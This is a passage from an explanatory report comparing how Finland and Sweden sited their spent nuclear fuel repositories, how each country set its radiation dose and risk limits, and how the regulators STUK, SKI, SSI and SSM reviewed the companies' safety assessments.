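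Despite these criticisms, the government accepted KBS-3 in November 2001 as the planning basis for site investigations and let SKB proceed. Drilling began in 2002 in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, after both municipal councils had agreed to it.

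## How Eurajoki and Östhammar came to accept a repository, 1983 to 2009

When SKB began drilling in Östhammar and Oskarshamn in 2002, Finland had already chosen Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. Many places in both countries had acceptable rock, so the choice came to depend heavily on which councils would accept a repository.

### Finland narrows its list

In 1983 the Finnish government set the power companies a target: by the end of 2000, they were to investigate and select a site where they could build a repository if one was needed. TVO, which runs the reactors at Olkiluoto, led the search. The other nuclear company, the state-owned IVO, had less need of a site because it shipped the spent fuel from its Loviisa plant to the Soviet Union and later to Russia.

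TVO narrowed a large number of areas to 85, partly by considering who owned the land and whether the municipality was likely to accept a repository. In 1987 it chose five for preliminary studies: Olkiluoto, Veitsivaara, Kivetty, Romuvaara and Syyry. Detailed work began in 1992 at Olkiluoto, Kivetty and Romuvaara.

In 1994 the Finnish parliament banned both the export and the import of nuclear waste. IVO could no longer send its fuel to Russia, so in 1995 it joined TVO in founding Posiva, and Loviisa became the fourth candidate site. Posiva judged the rock at all four sites suitable, so it chose between them on acceptance and cost. SKB similarly found little difference between its three hypothetical sites in SR 97.

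The companies also had a political reason to care about local acceptance. Parliament had rejected a new reactor in September 1993, and the unsolved waste problem was one of the main arguments against it. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo 2008) describes how the site search changed during the 1990s from a systematic strategy to a more flexible one that treated local acceptance as a criterion. By then TVO was preparing to ask parliament for a reactor again.

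### From application to parliament's vote

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wants to build a major nuclear facility must first ask the government for a decision in principle. Posiva applied on 26 May 1999 for a repository at Olkiluoto. It argued that most of Finland's spent fuel was already there, so little would have to be transported, and that attitudes in Eurajoki were favourable.

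The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001) describes the next steps. Posiva sent a description of the project to every household in Eurajoki and the neighbouring municipalities, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry held a public hearing in Eurajoki in November 1999. The ministry asked for opinions from other ministries, the neighbouring councils and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, among others. The Swedish inspectorate SKI commented on behalf of the Swedish authorities. STUK wrote a preliminary safety appraisal, and Posiva was able to reply to all the comments.

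The Act allowed the government to approve the project only if the host municipality's council supported it and nothing had come to light suggesting that the facility could not be built safely. If both conditions were met, the government weighed the benefits and drawbacks for society as a whole, taking into account energy supply, the suitability of the site and the effects on the environment.

Eurajoki's council voted in favour of the repository on 24 January 2000, by 20 votes to 7, and its decision became legally valid that November. The government decided in Posiva's favour on 21 December 2000. Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, with one abstention and 37 members absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

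The majority was so large partly because Posiva had postponed its request to bury fuel from new reactors. Its original application covered up to 9,000 tonnes of uranium, including fuel from two reactors that Finland might build later. In November 2000 Posiva asked the government to postpone the part about new reactors, and the government approved at most about 4,000 tonnes, enough for the four existing reactors. Members of parliament who opposed new reactors could therefore vote to bury waste that already existed. The government denied any link between the repository and a new reactor, but Nuclear Engineering International wrote that the vote was certain to help pave the way for a fifth. In May 2002 parliament approved the new reactor and another 2,500 tonnes for the repository.

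### What the early yes rested on

Posiva's main evidence on long-term safety was TILA-99, its 1999 assessment of a KBS-3 repository at the four candidate sites. It also had measurements from surface investigations at Olkiluoto and an environmental impact assessment that predicted small effects and no harm to health. Posiva told the government that the health and environmental effects were close to nothing even in the most pessimistic assessments.

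STUK's appraisal found nothing to indicate that Posiva could not build a safe repository at Olkiluoto, and it concluded that a favourable decision was justifiable "in this phase". This standard was much easier to meet than confirming that the repository would be safe. It resembled the "good prospects" that the Swedish government had asked SKB to show before drilling, and it was appropriate because nobody had yet seen the rock at repository depth.

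The decision permitted Posiva to dig underground research facilities and study the site in detail. The government would consider again whether the project served society when deciding on each of the two later licences. The decision would lapse if Posiva did not apply for the construction licence within 15 years. Posiva would have no right to compensation if the government refused that licence.

The Finnish Government also listed evidence that Posiva still had to provide. Posiva had to show how the canisters and backfill would perform in salty groundwater and under heat from the fuel, and that neither a weakness in one barrier nor a foreseeable geological change would endanger long-term safety. It could continue its investigations at its own expense while these questions remained open.

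Eurajoki's council, by contrast, had a binding say only at the decision in principle, not at the later licences. The government could still refuse Posiva after seeing the results from underground, but the municipality could no longer veto the project.

### Why Eurajoki agreed

As late as 1993, Eurajoki's council voted to keep a rule against burying high-level nuclear waste in the municipality, but in December 1994 it voted to remove it. Between the two votes, parliament banned the export and import of nuclear waste, which probably explains part of the change. The ban meant that Finnish waste had to stay in Finland, and it removed much of the fear that Eurajoki would end up with other countries' waste.

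Eurajoki also had financial reasons to accept the repository. Kojo calculates that TVO paid the municipality €18.5 million in tax between 1984 and 1990, about a third of its tax revenue. A reform in the early 1990s replaced the business tax on nuclear companies with a property tax, and the municipality's finances suffered. Posiva estimated that the repository would bring in at most about €1.8 million a year in property tax. Some councillors had also come to believe that Posiva might build it a few hundred metres away in the neighbouring municipality, which would then collect the tax.

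In August 1995 Eurajoki and TVO signed a cooperation agreement. TVO promised to cover the proven costs its activities caused the municipality and to take account of the municipality's interests. Eurajoki promised to make decisions about the company objectively, with enough expertise and without delay.

From January 1998, a working party of local politicians, the municipal manager, TVO and Posiva negotiated compensation, meeting 21 times before the council's vote in January 2000. The talks centred on the Vuojoki mansion, which housed the municipality's old people's home. On 3 May 1999, three weeks before Posiva applied, the council approved an agreement under which Posiva leased the mansion and lent Eurajoki €6.9 million to build a new home. The municipality repaid the loan with Posiva's rent. It approved further agreements with TVO in the month of the vote.

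Jalonen (2014), in presentation slides, puts more weight on familiarity. Residents were used to nuclear plants, which had run well, created trust and benefited them. The repository also offered more jobs. He adds that councillors voted on their own opinions whatever their party thought, and that Eurajoki had never had a Green Party.

### How free the choice was

Kojo argues that accounts of Finland's smooth site selection leave out the compensation talks. He attributes much of the success to TVO's role, the municipality's dependence on the company, and the partnership between TVO and leading local politicians. He reconstructed the talks from the working party's minutes, which the Supreme Administrative Court opened to researchers in June 2006. The minutes are condensed, and he did not study informal contacts, so he cannot show how far private persuasion changed anyone's vote.

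Compensation alone does not make a vote unfree. Seven councillors voted against the project, and the other twenty knew what the municipality stood to gain. Three other candidate sites remained, so Finland would still have had options if the council had refused. But a refusal would not have moved the fuel already in Olkiluoto's storage pools. Supporters of the repository warned that the fuel might stay there, or go to another municipality along with the tax revenue.

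A more serious objection is that Eurajoki had no expertise of its own. In Sweden, municipalities received money from the national Nuclear Waste Fund for information work on the repository. Finnish municipalities had no comparable right to commission state-funded studies, had no say in the technical research on safety, and did not spend their own money on it. The council therefore had to rely on Posiva's account and STUK's appraisal of it. Its vote is good evidence that it was willing to host a repository, but adds very little to the evidence that the repository is safe.

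The council majority also did not represent all residents equally. In a June 2008 postal survey of Eurajoki, men and more prosperous residents were more likely to be understanding about the siting of spent fuel, while women and less well-off residents were more likely to reject it.

### Sweden turns to volunteers

SKB's test drilling in the 1980s met angry protests, according to *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste* (nuclear-news, 2026), in which committee members recount what SKB told them in September 2026. By the late 1980s SKB believed that Sweden had suitable rock everywhere, but it had yet to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger".

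SKB changed its approach and asked municipalities whether they wanted to find out how a repository might affect them. It invited every local authority in Sweden in 1992, according to *NWS employees visit nuclear waste facilities in Sweden during international learning trip*, a blog post from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. Eight showed interest, and SKB studied their economies and social conditions as well as their rock, looking for interests it shared with residents.

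Two of the eight, Storuman and Malå, are in the sparsely populated north. Voters rejected the repository in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left both. These withdrawals are better evidence that consent mattered than anything SKB reports about itself, because SKB lost two candidates by leaving. SKB publicises praise for its siting process from an International Atomic Energy Agency review, and it cites polls showing large majorities in favour in the host municipalities, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Those polls cover the communities that stayed in the process, so they don't measure opinion in the ones that left.

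The Swedish search, like Finland's, ended at places that already had nuclear plants. Östhammar had the Forsmark reactors and, since 1988, Sweden's repository for short-lived waste. Oskarshamn had reactors and the national store for spent fuel. Both councils were willing to host the spent fuel repository, so SKB could choose between them on geology. In June 2009 it chose Forsmark, where its surveys had found very few water-bearing fractures at the planned depth.

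Swedish municipalities did not collect property tax on nuclear facilities, so they lacked the incentive that had strongly influenced Eurajoki. They also gave their binding answer much later in the process. Östhammar did not vote on the repository until 2020, after the regulator and the court had reviewed SKB's full safety case, whereas Eurajoki had voted before anyone dug a research tunnel.

The Swedish veto was weaker in law, however. The Environmental Code allows the government to override a council that refuses a nuclear waste facility if the project is of the utmost national importance and no other suitable site is available. Kojo noted doubts about whether the Swedish veto would hold in a conflict between a municipality and the state, whereas the Finnish Act left no such doubt. The government never had to decide whether to override a refusal, because Östhammar agreed. SKB's withdrawal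 from the north suggests that it did not want a site that depended on an override.

### The Finnish Act of 2026

In June 2026 the Finnish parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act, which the government intends to bring into force on 1 January 2027. It aims primarily to keep nuclear energy safe and in the overall interest of society, to ensure that Finland's nuclear waste is managed properly, and to prevent nuclear power from contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons. The government also wants it to speed up new reactor projects, including small reactors near towns. The Act also covers any future spent fuel repository, and it separates questions that the 1987 Act combined.

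The decision in principle remains, but in a more general form. Under the text in *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), from the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta), the government still judges whether a project serves the overall interest of society. It considers the project's necessity, effects, risks and schedule, and the developer's competence. It no longer judges the site in detail, and the full environmental impact assessment moves to the construction licence. STUK separately assesses whether the site is suitable and whether the design can meet the safety requirements.

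Parliament also loses its power to ratify the decision, so the new procedure would have no equivalent of the 159 votes of 2001. The government makes the ruling and then reports on it to parliament. The Economic Affairs Committee defends this in Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), arguing that parliament sets the conditions for nuclear projects through the Act itself. The Constitutional Law Committee found the arrangement compatible with the constitution.

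The municipality keeps its veto but uses it later. Before a company can apply for a construction licence, it needs a statement of support from the host municipality, favourable opinions from STUK on the site and the design, and a finished environmental assessment. The council can therefore wait to read STUK's opinions and the assessment before it votes. In 2000, Eurajoki's council had to vote without such documents for a construction-ready design. The council can also block a plant by refusing to zone the land for it, or appeal against the construction licence.

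A council that votes later will probably be better informed, but it may also find it harder to refuse. In 2000 the government could not rule until Eurajoki had agreed. Under the new Act, the government can declare a project good for the country, and the developer can spend years and a good deal of money on it, before any council casts a binding vote.

The ban on importing nuclear waste for burial, which helped to change minds in Eurajoki in 1994, remains in the new Act. But the government may permit companies to treat and store foreign waste in Finland temporarily, partly so that Posiva can sell the use of its encapsulation plant. The Eduskunta committee kept the ban for now, mainly for public acceptance, and thinks Finland should reconsider its rules on importing and exporting waste in future.

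## The safety rules: dose limits, risk limits and retrievability, 1998 to 2008

A municipality that agrees to host a repository relies on national rules to define what counts as safe. Sweden limits the yearly risk of harm to the most exposed people. Finland limits the yearly radiation dose to the most exposed people for several thousand years, and after that limits how much of each radioactive substance may reach the surface. For a time the two countries also differed on retrievability, the possibility of removing canisters after disposal.

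SSI adopted the Swedish rule on 28 September 1998. It had asked 75 organisations for comments on the draft, about 20 of them abroad. In 2005, after the NEA's reviewers had asked for clearer guidance, SSI added general advice on applying the rule. SSM reissued the rule and the advice together in December 2008. In Finland, the government issued a decision on spent fuel disposal in 1999 and replaced it with a decree in 2008.

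### Sweden's limit of one in a million

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's regulations (2009) limit the yearly risk of harm from a closed repository to one in a million "for a representative individual in the group exposed to the greatest risk". Harm here means cancer, fatal or not, and hereditary damage.

To compare a calculated dose with this limit, assessors need to know how much harm a given dose does. SSM uses a coefficient from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose recommendations the Swedish authorities follow. In 1990 the Commission put the risk at 7.3 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The calculation is:

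yearly risk = expected yearly dose × 0.073 per sievert

Dividing one in a million by 0.073 gives 0.0000137 sievert, or about 14 microsieverts a year. SSI rounded this to "about 15". Natural radiation from space, the ground and the body gives a person roughly 1,000 microsieverts (1 millisievert) a year, so the repository may add about 1.4 per cent to that dose.

The expected dose is the dose multiplied by the probability of receiving it. If a leak would give somebody 100 microsieverts a year but has a one in ten chance of happening, the expected dose is 10 microsieverts a year and the repository passes.

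The Swedish Radiation Protection Institute (SSI, 2000) explains in a commentary on its rule why it chose risk over dose. The operator of a nuclear plant can reduce its actual releases or shut the plant down, but nobody knows whether anything will escape from a closed repository, when, where it will reach the surface, or how the people there will live. SSI also wanted a measure that would let society compare this protection with other kinds.

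SSI set the limit low because it argued that people who use an energy source for fifty years should not use up the acceptable harm from energy production for the thousands of years that follow. It assumed ten similar repositories in one region, with overlapping releases. At the limit, they would together give a person about 0.14 millisievert a year, close to the 0.1 millisievert that SSI allowed an operating nuclear plant to give its most exposed neighbours. The number ten is arbitrary, but the assumption is cautious because Sweden is unlikely to build that many in one place.

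Assessors normally average the risk over everyone whose risk lies between the highest value and a tenth of it. If only a few people are exposed, for example because they drink from one drilled well, SSM's general advice allows a highest individual risk of one in 100,000, or about 137 microsieverts a year. This is ten times the standard limit. A well is a likely route for a small leak to reach people, so the looser limit could decide whether a repository complies.

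### Keeping unlikely events from disappearing

A company could make a bad outcome look harmless by multiplying it by a very small probability. The Swedish advice contains several safeguards against this. SKB must assess a few possible climate futures separately and show that the repository meets the limit in each. If it assigns any of them a probability below one, it must justify the figure.

Another safeguard covers events such as a major earthquake, which could badly harm the people living in one period and nobody else. SSM wants the company to report the risk from such events calculated in two ways. Suppose an earthquake has a one in ten chance of happening within 100,000 years and would cause a leak lasting 1,000 years. During the leak, the people affected would receive 0.27 millisievert a year, a yearly risk of 20 in a million. The first calculation multiplies that risk by the chance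 that any particular year falls within the leak, which is one in 1,000. This gives an average risk of 0.02 in a million, far below the limit. The second multiplies it by the chance that the earthquake happens at all, which gives 2 in a million, twice the limit.

Companies must report human intrusion separately, including a case in which somebody drills into the repository. SSI considered the probability of future drilling too uncertain to let it affect the requirements for an undisturbed repository. Companies need not calculate the dose to the intruders, but they must show how well the damaged repository would protect everyone else.

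SSM also asks for an analysis in which one or more important barrier functions fail during the first thousand years, to show how much each barrier contributes. The Swedish regulators had found too little analysis of this kind in SR 97.

Besides meeting the limit, the company must use the best available technique, meaning the most effective way to limit releases without unreasonable cost, and keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. SSI reasoned that nobody can weigh costs against benefits for an unknown society in the remote future, but that a small release is better than a large one whoever is alive then. SSM therefore gives the best available technique priority if the two principles conflict.

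### Finland's dose and release limits

Finland limits the dose to 0.1 millisievert a year for at least several thousand years after closure. STUK's guide *Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) defines the person the limit protects as the average member of a self-sustaining family or small village near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well. For larger groups around a big lake or along the coast, the highest acceptable dose is between 1 and 10 microsieverts, depending on the size of the group.

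These limits apply to the repository's expected evolution. In STUK's *Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority Regulation on the Safety of Disposal* (2018), this covers both the case in which everything works as planned and cases in which one or more long-term safety functions deteriorate. Posiva must assess rare events separately, including rock movements that could break canisters. It must show that events causing significant exposure are very unlikely and that their widespread effects would be small. The guide's rare events also include people drilling a medium-deep well at the site or boring into a canister.

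After the first several thousand years, Finland limits how much radioactivity can reach the living environment each year. The limits are in gigabecquerels, and one gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second.

| Radioactive substances | Yearly release limit for each (gigabecquerels) |
|---|---|
| Long-lived, alpha-emitting radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium and curium | 0.03 |
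| Selenium-79, niobium-94, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium | 0.3 |
| Tin-126 | 1 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 |
| Palladium-107 | 100 |

A repository could stay under each of these limits and still release too much in total. Posiva must therefore divide each release by its limit, and the fractions must add up to less than one. Suppose that in one year the repository releases 0.02 gigabecquerel of iodine-129, 0.09 of carbon-14, 3 of nickel-59 and 0.009 of radium-226. The fractions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, so the repository passes. If the radium release rises to 0.015 gigabecquerel, half of its own limit, the sum is 1.1 and the repository fails.

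Posiva may average the releases over up to 100 years, so a short peak can exceed the limits if releases in the surrounding decades are low enough.

### How the proof changes with time

The Swedish rules divide the future into periods and require less certainty for later ones. For the first thousand years, SKB must make a detailed quantitative analysis based on measurements. It must describe how the repository fills with water, how the temperature changes and how the land rises. SSI considered this period the most important because the waste is most hazardous then. It also regarded a thousand years as the longest period that existing legal traditions could cover, since society rarely makes rules for even a hundred years ahead.

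SKB must continue the quantitative analysis to about 100,000 years, long enough to include a full glacial cycle. The calculated risk is still judged against the limit, but SSM advises SKB to add other evidence, such as how well the barriers would work and how much radioactive material would move through the rock.

After that, SKB should continue the analysis for as long as it helps to improve the design, up to a million years. For simplicity, SKB may assume that the same glacial cycle repeats. SSM considers a strict comparison with the risk limit "not meaningful" over such long periods. If the calculated risk exceeds the limit, SKB must explain why and describe what could reduce the risk, but the repository does not automatically fail.

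Geologists can say something useful about rock a million years ahead, but calculating a dose also requires assumptions about where people will live, what they will eat and where they will get their water. SSI pointed out that humans may no longer exist by then. It therefore treated doses calculated for the remote future as indicators. If one design gives a lower dose than another under the same assumptions, it is probably the better design, even though neither figure is a prediction of what anyone will receive.

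Finland's release limits address the same problem because the main test requires no assumptions about diet or wells. STUK had to consider those assumptions when it set the limits, since the government requires that the radiation effects be no greater than those of natural radioactive material in the Earth's crust. STUK settled these questions in advance, so Posiva cannot choose a convenient future population. Posiva must also estimate doses for the later period, using simplified models of several possible surface environments.

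SSI held that future doses are no less harmful than present ones, so Sweden's looser comparison with the limit after 100,000 years needs justification. The best answer is that SSI was allowing for uncertainty in the calculations, not giving future people less weight. That is reasonable for doses, which depend on unknown living habits. It is a weaker reason for Sweden to have no firm limit on releases from the rock, although Finland has one.

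### One leak under both rules

A hypothetical leak shows how the limits compare. Suppose a damaged canister releases 0.05 gigabecquerel of iodine-129 a year into groundwater that people drink. Each adult drinks 600 litres a year and receives 0.11 microsievert for each becquerel swallowed, the usual international figure. The example ignores food to keep the arithmetic simple. If the iodine mixes into 100,000 cubic metres of water a year, each adult receives 33 microsieverts a year. If it mixes into ten times as much water, the dose is 3.3 microsieverts.

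| Who drinks the water | Yearly dose (microsieverts) | Sweden, up to about 100,000 years | Finland, first several thousand years | Finland, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family with a well | 33 | Passes: 2.4 in a million, against 10 in a million for a few people | Passes: limit 100 | Passes: half the iodine limit |
| A small village | 33 | Fails: 2.4 in a million, against 1 in a million | Passes: limit 100 | Passes: half the iodine limit |
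| A larger lakeside population | 3.3 | Passes: 0.24 in a million | Depends on the group's size: limit 1 to 10 | Passes: half the iodine limit |

Which country's rule is stricter depends on the size of the exposed group. For a village, Sweden's limit of 14 microsieverts is about seven times stricter than Finland's 100, assuming that SSM would regard a village as more than "a few individuals". For a single family, Finland is slightly stricter, since it limits the average dose to 100 microsieverts and Sweden accepts about 137 for the most exposed person. Finland is also stricter for large populations.

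Probability can also reverse the comparison. If the leak were ten times larger, so that the villagers received 330 microsieverts, but had only a 2 per cent chance of happening, the Swedish risk would be 0.48 in a million, which passes. Under the Finnish rule, the dose would be more than three times the limit if the leak belonged to the expected evolution. If STUK accepted that the leak was a rare event, the dose limit would not apply, and STUK would judge whether the event was improbable enough. The Swedish regulator therefore has to check the probabilities closely, while STUK has to check which scenarios Posiva classes as expected and which as rare.

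After several thousand years, the results depend mostly on dilution, but the Finnish test gives the same result however much water the iodine mixes with. The Swedish result differs by a factor of ten between the village and the lakeside population, although the repository leaks the same amount in both cases. Finland's test for this period is the better measure of the repository, while Sweden's is closer to what people care about, if the assumptions about those people are sensible.

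### Should later generations be able to take the fuel back?

The Finnish government's 1999 decision required that people could reopen the repository if technical progress made this worthwhile. The 2008 decree dropped the requirement, as STUK (2015) records in its assessment for the construction licence, but Finnish regulation continued to address the subject. Under the decision in principle, which the government made while the 1999 rule was in force, Posiva could not receive a construction licence until it had submitted a description of how it could reopen the repository, what might affect the work and what it would cost. STUK's 2018 guide also has a section on reversibility.

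The Swedish regulator SSI's regulations never required retrievability. A company may include features that make inspection, repair or retrieval easier, or intrusion harder, but it must report how they affect the repository's ability to protect people, which takes priority.

The Swedish government's nuclear waste council, then called KASAM, summed up the dilemma in the subtitle of a report, "responsibility of current generation, freedom of future generations" (KASAM, 2007). Retrievability lets later generations change course if they find a better way to treat the waste, discover a flaw in the method, or want the uranium and plutonium that remain in the fuel. Present-day experts could be wrong, and their mistakes would be most serious if the decisions could not be reversed.

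The argument against easy access is that it can weaken a repository that has to work unattended. Shafts left open could become paths for water, and somebody would have to guard them. SSI would not accept long interim storage as a final solution. It also held that each society is responsible for its own deliberate actions, so the repository's designers need not plan for the consequences if later people knowingly dig up the fuel.

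The KBS-3 design reduces this conflict. The thick copper canister should stay sealed for a very long time, so workers could remove it without spreading radioactive material even after the tunnels are filled with clay. Posiva and SKB developed and tested a method that uses salt water to remove the clay around a canister. STUK concluded that workers could safely open the tunnels and retrieve the canisters with current methods, and that this possibility did not weaken long-term safety. Workers would still have to deal with hot rock and radiation from the canisters. Finland therefore lost little in practice when it dropped the 1999 requirement.

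Retrieval is much less useful if the barriers fail, because Posiva's plan for it depends on canisters that are still tight. If the copper corroded faster than expected, people would have the most reason to retrieve the fuel when doing so was most dangerous. They would also have to discover the problem, perhaps with nobody monitoring the site. Retrievability is therefore more valuable while the repository is operating, when the company can inspect its work and stop, than centuries later.

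### The rules in force in 2026

The Swedish limit from 1998 still applies. The consolidated Swedish text by Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM, 2008) now refers to the Radiation Protection Act of 2018 but keeps the 1990 definition of harm. SSM may still grant exceptions on special grounds, as the 1998 version allowed, but since the 2008 reissue only if they do not defeat the purpose of the rules. Regeringskansliet's *Sweden's Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (2024) describes a government inquiry into faster licensing of nuclear facilities, which will also consider how the waste programme should handle fuel from new reactors.

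Finland's numerical limits come from the Nuclear Energy Decree and STUK's guide of February 2018. STUK's requirements are binding, but the company may propose another solution if it convincingly shows that the result is equally safe. These rules remain in force until the new Nuclear Energy Act takes effect.

The 1987 Act required safety to be as high as "practically possible". The new Act, as adopted by the Eduskunta, requires a nuclear facility to be as safe as reasonably practicable measures can make it, and safety measures to be in proportion to the risks. A company could use this wording to argue against an expensive improvement with a small benefit. The wording also brings Finland closer to the Swedish definition of best available technique, which excludes unreasonable costs.

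The Act keeps the principles that doses must be as low as reasonably practicable and that nobody's dose may exceed the legal limit. Its chapter of general principles contains no figures for repositories, but it requires companies to demonstrate reliably that they meet the safety requirements. Companies must also keep improving safety as research and operating experience accumulate, wherever the improvements are justified and reasonably practicable.

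## How the Finnish and Swedish regulators learned to check the assessments

In Sweden and Finland, small authorities had to check the companies' calculations against the dose and release limits. They had far fewer people than the companies and depended on them for nearly all the measurements. If they had started learning the subject only when an application arrived, they would have had to take most of its contents on trust. Both regulators therefore started years earlier, SKI mainly by doing its own assessments and STUK by supervising work underground.

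### Project-90 and SITE-94

In Project-90, published in 1991, SKI did its own safety assessment of a spent fuel repository. It began another, SITE-94, in August 1992 and spent 1996 completing the report. SKI's *Deep Repository Performance Assessment Project* (1997) names a project group of eight, helped by three expert advisers and many consultants.

The group placed a small hypothetical repository of the KBS-3 design, little changed since 1983, in the rock at Äspö, where SKB had its underground laboratory. SKB supplied the data, and SKI reinterpreted much of it. SKI wanted practice before SKB asked for a decision. It did not set out to judge whether a repository at Äspö would be safe, and nobody planned to build one there.

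The staff started by drawing a diagram of everything that could affect the repository. It had 161 boxes for features, events and processes, and 668 lines showing which of them influence one another. They then assigned every box and line to a group of specialists, so that someone was responsible for each issue. Next, they assumed that one canister had failed and calculated what would escape, first if outside conditions never changed, and then over a future with repeated ice ages, permafrost and changes in sea level.

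In most of the calculations with unchanging conditions, doses came near the official targets only if many canisters failed between 1,000 and 100,000 years after closure. But SKI thought that only one or two failures would be acceptable if the clay had degraded and the leak followed a route where the rock held little back. It considered this combination very unlikely before the next glaciation. The rock at Äspö varied so much that it was a very effective barrier along some routes to the surface and had almost no effect along others. If meltwater carried oxygen down to a failed canister, the canister and clay would lose nearly all their technetium-99.

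SKI's staff had never handled site data before and had to work out how to turn raw measurements into inputs for a safety calculation. The measurements at Äspö were consistent with more than one model of the rock, so the staff kept several models in the calculations. Anyone who has done this knows that SKB must have faced similar choices, and can ask why it chose as it did. *Abstraction of information in repository performance assessments* (1995), a conference paper with examples from SITE-94, argues that assessors cannot avoid simplifying, so they must keep scrutinising and updating their choices.

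Working on SITE-94 probably helped SKI to review SR 97, which also used the rock at Äspö for one of its three repositories. SKI and SSI objected that SKB had not adequately analysed cases in which several barriers worked badly at once, and SKI had already seen in SITE-94 how much worse the results became in such cases.

SITE-94 was incomplete, however. SKI never calculated the effects of the less certain scenarios, and it gave little attention to gas, microbes or the long-term behaviour of the clay. It said that parts of the method needed more work before it could use them as a regulator. SKI also had its own work reviewed, and NEA's *The SKI SITE-94 Project* (1997) gives the findings of the review team, which included specialists from American, British, French and Canadian organisations.

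### Following the drilling

SKI expected the site investigations at Forsmark and in Oskarshamn to produce so much information that its staff would struggle to absorb it afterwards. In February 2002 it set up a group of earth scientists called INSITE to follow the work as it happened. *INSITE Summary Report* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2010) describes a core group of six, covering geology, groundwater flow, groundwater chemistry and rock engineering. The group was to meet two or three times a year and write SKI a commentary after each meeting. SSI formed a less active group, OVERSITE, for the surface environment.

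SKI also wanted some influence over SKB, so that the company could fill gaps in its data during the investigations. But SKB had not yet applied for a licence, so most of their dealings were informal, and SKI had to protect the independence of its advisers. INSITE's members could formally approach SKB only through SKI, and they did not attend official meetings between SKI and SKB. They could answer questions from outsiders if they made clear that they spoke for themselves.

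The municipalities also used the regulators' knowledge before SKB had submitted an application. SKI and SSI's *Myndigheternas granskning av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsbedömningar för Forsmark och Laxemar* (2008) mainly checked whether SKB's early investigations were extensive and good enough. At the municipalities' request, the two authorities also tried to establish whether either site had weaknesses so obvious that it would probably fail to meet the rules.

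Until SKI and SSI merged into SSM in 2008, SKI oversaw the engineering and safety of the repository while SSI dealt with the radiation doses. By then the regulators had commented on SR-Can, SKB's 2006 trial assessment. SKB recorded how SR-Site dealt with each comment and gave SSM the document on request. It had used earlier drafts of the document to plan SR-Site, so the regulators' criticism shaped the application before SSM received it.

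### How SSM organised the review of SR-Site

SSM spent March 2011 to the end of 2012 deciding whether SKB's application was good enough to review in depth. Strömberg and Dverstorp (2014), both SSM staff members, describe the review in *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*. SSM hired almost 30 outside experts or organisations, who provided nearly half of its capacity for the review. It also consulted organisations across Sweden and arranged the NEA's review. According to NEA (2012), all contact between the NEA's team and SKB went through SSM.

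The outside experts wrote reports called Technical Notes, which SSM published as the experts' own opinions. In one of them, *Initial Review of SR-Site Main Report*, Bennet (2012) reviewed the main report of almost 900 pages. SKB's risk figure depends heavily on how many canisters fail. Bennet could not trace how SKB had estimated the number of holes in which the clay might erode and the canister fail, partly because SKB had not explained clearly how its groundwater models treated the positions of the holes. An independent team would have had to study the supporting reports to confirm the number. He also could not tell which of the many documents SKB cited were part of the safety assessment, and he suggested that SSM ask.

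SSM meanwhile tried to reproduce SKB's dose calculations with its own models. In the main phase that followed, it used independent modelling to explore how much safety depended on particular barriers and on SKB's assumptions. It also gave outside experts about 30 new, narrower assignments.

By early 2014, SSM had sent SKB about 60 requests for more information. Some were only for minor clarifications, while a few about the copper canister were for new research. SSM published the requests and SKB's answers, mostly in Swedish.

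The reviewers needed a way to decide which problems mattered. SSM had built a detailed database of issues before the application, but it proved too elaborate to use. A simpler system replaced it:

- A red issue could decide on its own whether the repository met the rules.
- A yellow issue could do so in combination with others.
- A green issue was not critical for compliance, but might be sensitive for other reasons.

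Reviewers had to consult their colleagues before giving an issue a high grade, and issues graded red also went to SSM's management. Colleagues could persuade a reviewer that an issue was less serious after considering its effect on the whole repository. SSM did not publish the grades because it expected them to change as new information arrived.

SSM also had to change how it hired experts. Before the application it had approached suppliers directly, but for the formal review the law required competitive tenders. Three suppliers usually competed for each assignment, and SSM chose between them on competence and cost, with strict rules on impartiality. Tendering brought in experts whom SSM had not used before and who had new ideas, but it also slowed the review and reduced contact between SSM's staff and the experts over technical details.

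### Could a canister start out with a hole?

SR 97 had included a few canisters that were flawed from the start, but by SR-Site SKB had ruled out the possibility that manufacturing errors would leave a hole through the copper shell. SSM's reviewers questioned that conclusion.

An argument that something cannot happen is difficult to review because, if it is wrong, reviewers cannot tell from it how severe the consequences would be. SSM mostly dealt with such arguments by asking SKB for more information.

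In this case SKB had also calculated what would happen if canisters had small holes, without claiming that any would. Strömberg and Dverstorp thought these calculations covered the question quite well. SKB had left the calculations out of its risk figure, so they did not show that defective canisters would be rare. But they separated the consequences of a hole from the chance of one, which depends on reliable manufacturing and on inspection methods that find flaws. SKB could work on both manufacturing and inspection before it sealed any fuel in a canister.

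That only partly settled the matter, and in 2014 SSM had not yet given its final view. Other questions about the canister were harder to settle this way. The copper must be able to stretch slowly under pressure without cracking. Short tests had given good results, but an outside expert doubted whether SKB understood well enough why adding phosphorus helped, or whether the benefit would last. Strömberg and Dverstorp acknowledged that definitive answers to some questions are extremely hard to get and may not be needed. In those cases, SSM's staff have to agree on how much uncertainty the rules allow.

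### STUK and the tunnels at Olkiluoto

After the Finnish parliament ratified the decision in principle in 2001, Posiva began building ONKALO, an underground facility for studying the rock at Olkiluoto. Posiva did not yet have a construction licence for a repository, but it planned to make ONKALO part of one. STUK therefore supervised the work with the same procedures it would use for a nuclear facility. This was sensible because poor work in a research tunnel could do lasting harm once the tunnel became part of the repository.

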